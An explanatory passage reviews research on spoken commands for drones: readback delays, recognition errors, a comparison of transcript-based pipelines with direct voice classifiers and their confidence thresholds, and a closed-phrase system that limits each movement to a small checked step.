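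Listening and deciding took between 4.5 and 5.4 seconds for sentences of five to ten words. An operator who gave 60 orders an hour would spend about five minutes of each hour checking them, and on a shared radio channel each readback would also block other messages. Ameri and colleagues cite an experiment in which sound feedback improved remote pilots' decisions when their workload was low but disoriented them when it was high. Reading back only orders that move a drone, and not requests for battery levels, would save some of the checking time.

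Speech recognition can also get the operator's answer wrong. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* describes a 1990s experiment in which people planned routes by talking to a computer. In four of the failed attempts, the computer proposed a poor route, the user rejected it, and recognition errors turned the rejection into an acceptance. Buttons for "yes" and "no" avoid this error. Repeating a name, even letter by letter, does not always help. Peng and colleagues describe a user who spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O", after which their system wrote "Zoe".

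### Going straight from voice to command

Some researchers leave out the transcript and train a model to choose a command directly from the sound. *Evaluating Voice Command Pipelines for Drone Control* (Simões, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of three systems for controlling a Tello, a small consumer drone, with six spoken Portuguese commands, such as "left" and "up". A cascade joined a speech recogniser to a version of Meta's Llama 3, a direct classifier picked one of the six commands from the sound, and a third system compared each recording with stored examples.

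Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users*, used more natural speech. They recorded 29 pairs of French-speaking students who had never flown a drone. In each pair, one student guided the other by voice towards targets the pilot could not see, using phrases such as "Uh... go left, no right". The model had to choose one of six directions or "no command". Their cascade passed Whisper's transcript to a small text classifier.

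| Study | System | Accuracy | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simões and colleagues | Cascade | 81% | 1.233 s |
| | Direct classifier | 99% | 0.021 s |
| | Comparison with stored examples | 74% | 0.006 s |
| Henry and colleagues, clear commands | Cascade | 79% | 0.202 s |
| | Direct classifier | 93% | 0.007 s |
| Henry and colleagues, all speech | Cascade | 59% | Not given separately |
| | Direct classifier | 82% | Not given separately |

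The 99% figure calls for caution because Simões and colleagues expanded their 1,190 recordings fivefold by adding noise and changing the pitch, and they do not report whether altered copies of one recording ended up in both the training and the test data. The French figures also call for caution because they come from the best of several versions. On average, Henry and colleagues' direct classifiers scored 87% on clear commands and 64% on all speech, still well ahead of the cascades (76% and 52%).

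Henry and colleagues' figures suggest that transcription errors help explain the cascade's poor result. On clear commands, the same text classifier reached 96% with transcripts typed by people and 79% with Whisper's. The researchers argue that transcription errors are not the explanation, because Whisper's WER on their recordings was only 6.6%. But errors can matter even when the average WER is low, since one wrong word in a one-word order such as "Avance" ("Forward") loses the whole command.

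Direct classifiers also seem to give more useful warnings than a language model that states its own confidence. The French model's median confidence was 0.81 when it was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. Henry and colleagues suggest rejecting anything below 0.636, which would have stopped 72.7% of the errors, and they claim this need not slow the system down. But they chose 0.636 because a quarter of the correct predictions fall below it. At 82% accuracy, 1,000 orders would include 180 errors. The threshold would stop about 131 of them, but it would also reject about 205 correct orders. The error rate among the accepted orders would fall from 18% to about 7%, and speakers would have to repeat about a third of their orders.

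Human pilots made a different movement from the one requested in 16.1% of the clear commands. Some may have been avoiding an obstacle or correcting an earlier movement, and the pilots were beginners, so this is not a fair measure of trained crews.

Speed matters most for steering, where the guide says "turn, turn, okay stop" and the drone overshoots if it responds late. A delay of 0.2 seconds is unimportant for an order to hold at a ridge, which takes a second or two to say. The 7-millisecond time also depends on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the French model took 106 milliseconds, just over the 100-millisecond limit that the paper cites for stable remote control.

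The main weakness of a direct classifier is its narrow range. The French model does not distinguish "a little to the left" from "far to the left", and it cannot name a drone or a place. It could not represent the conditional orders in the Pentagon's orchestrator contest. Even without a transcript, however, the system can read back the command.

### Limiting what a wrong order can do

*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* takes the opposite approach to free repair. Its prototype, from a team based mainly at the University of Notre Dame, uses a recogniser that accepts only a fixed list of phrases and marks everything else as unknown. The software then discards any result that isn't on the list. This resembles the grammars in the Air Force's cockpit tests, and it makes an invented sentence much less likely to become a command.

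A system with a closed list can still miss a negation. If somebody said "don't go left", the recogniser might mark "don't" as unknown. The software filters out noise before it looks for a match, so it might keep only "go left". The paper does not report a test of this.

The more important protection comes after recognition, when the software treats each order as a request for a small movement, at most one metre sideways or half a metre up or down in the paper's examples. It checks the planned path against the terrain and other drones, shortens the movement if necessary, and keeps monitoring while the drone flies. If the recogniser mistakes "right" for "left", the drone moves a metre the wrong way and the operator can correct it.

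The team has so far tested the prototype only in a laboratory with a simulated drone, and does not report its recognition accuracy. The one-metre limit suits adjustments to a drone that the operator can see, but not an order to fly to a distant ridge. For such orders, a designer could restrict the drone to an area approved before the mission. This would stop it from leaving the area, but not from going to the wrong place inside it.
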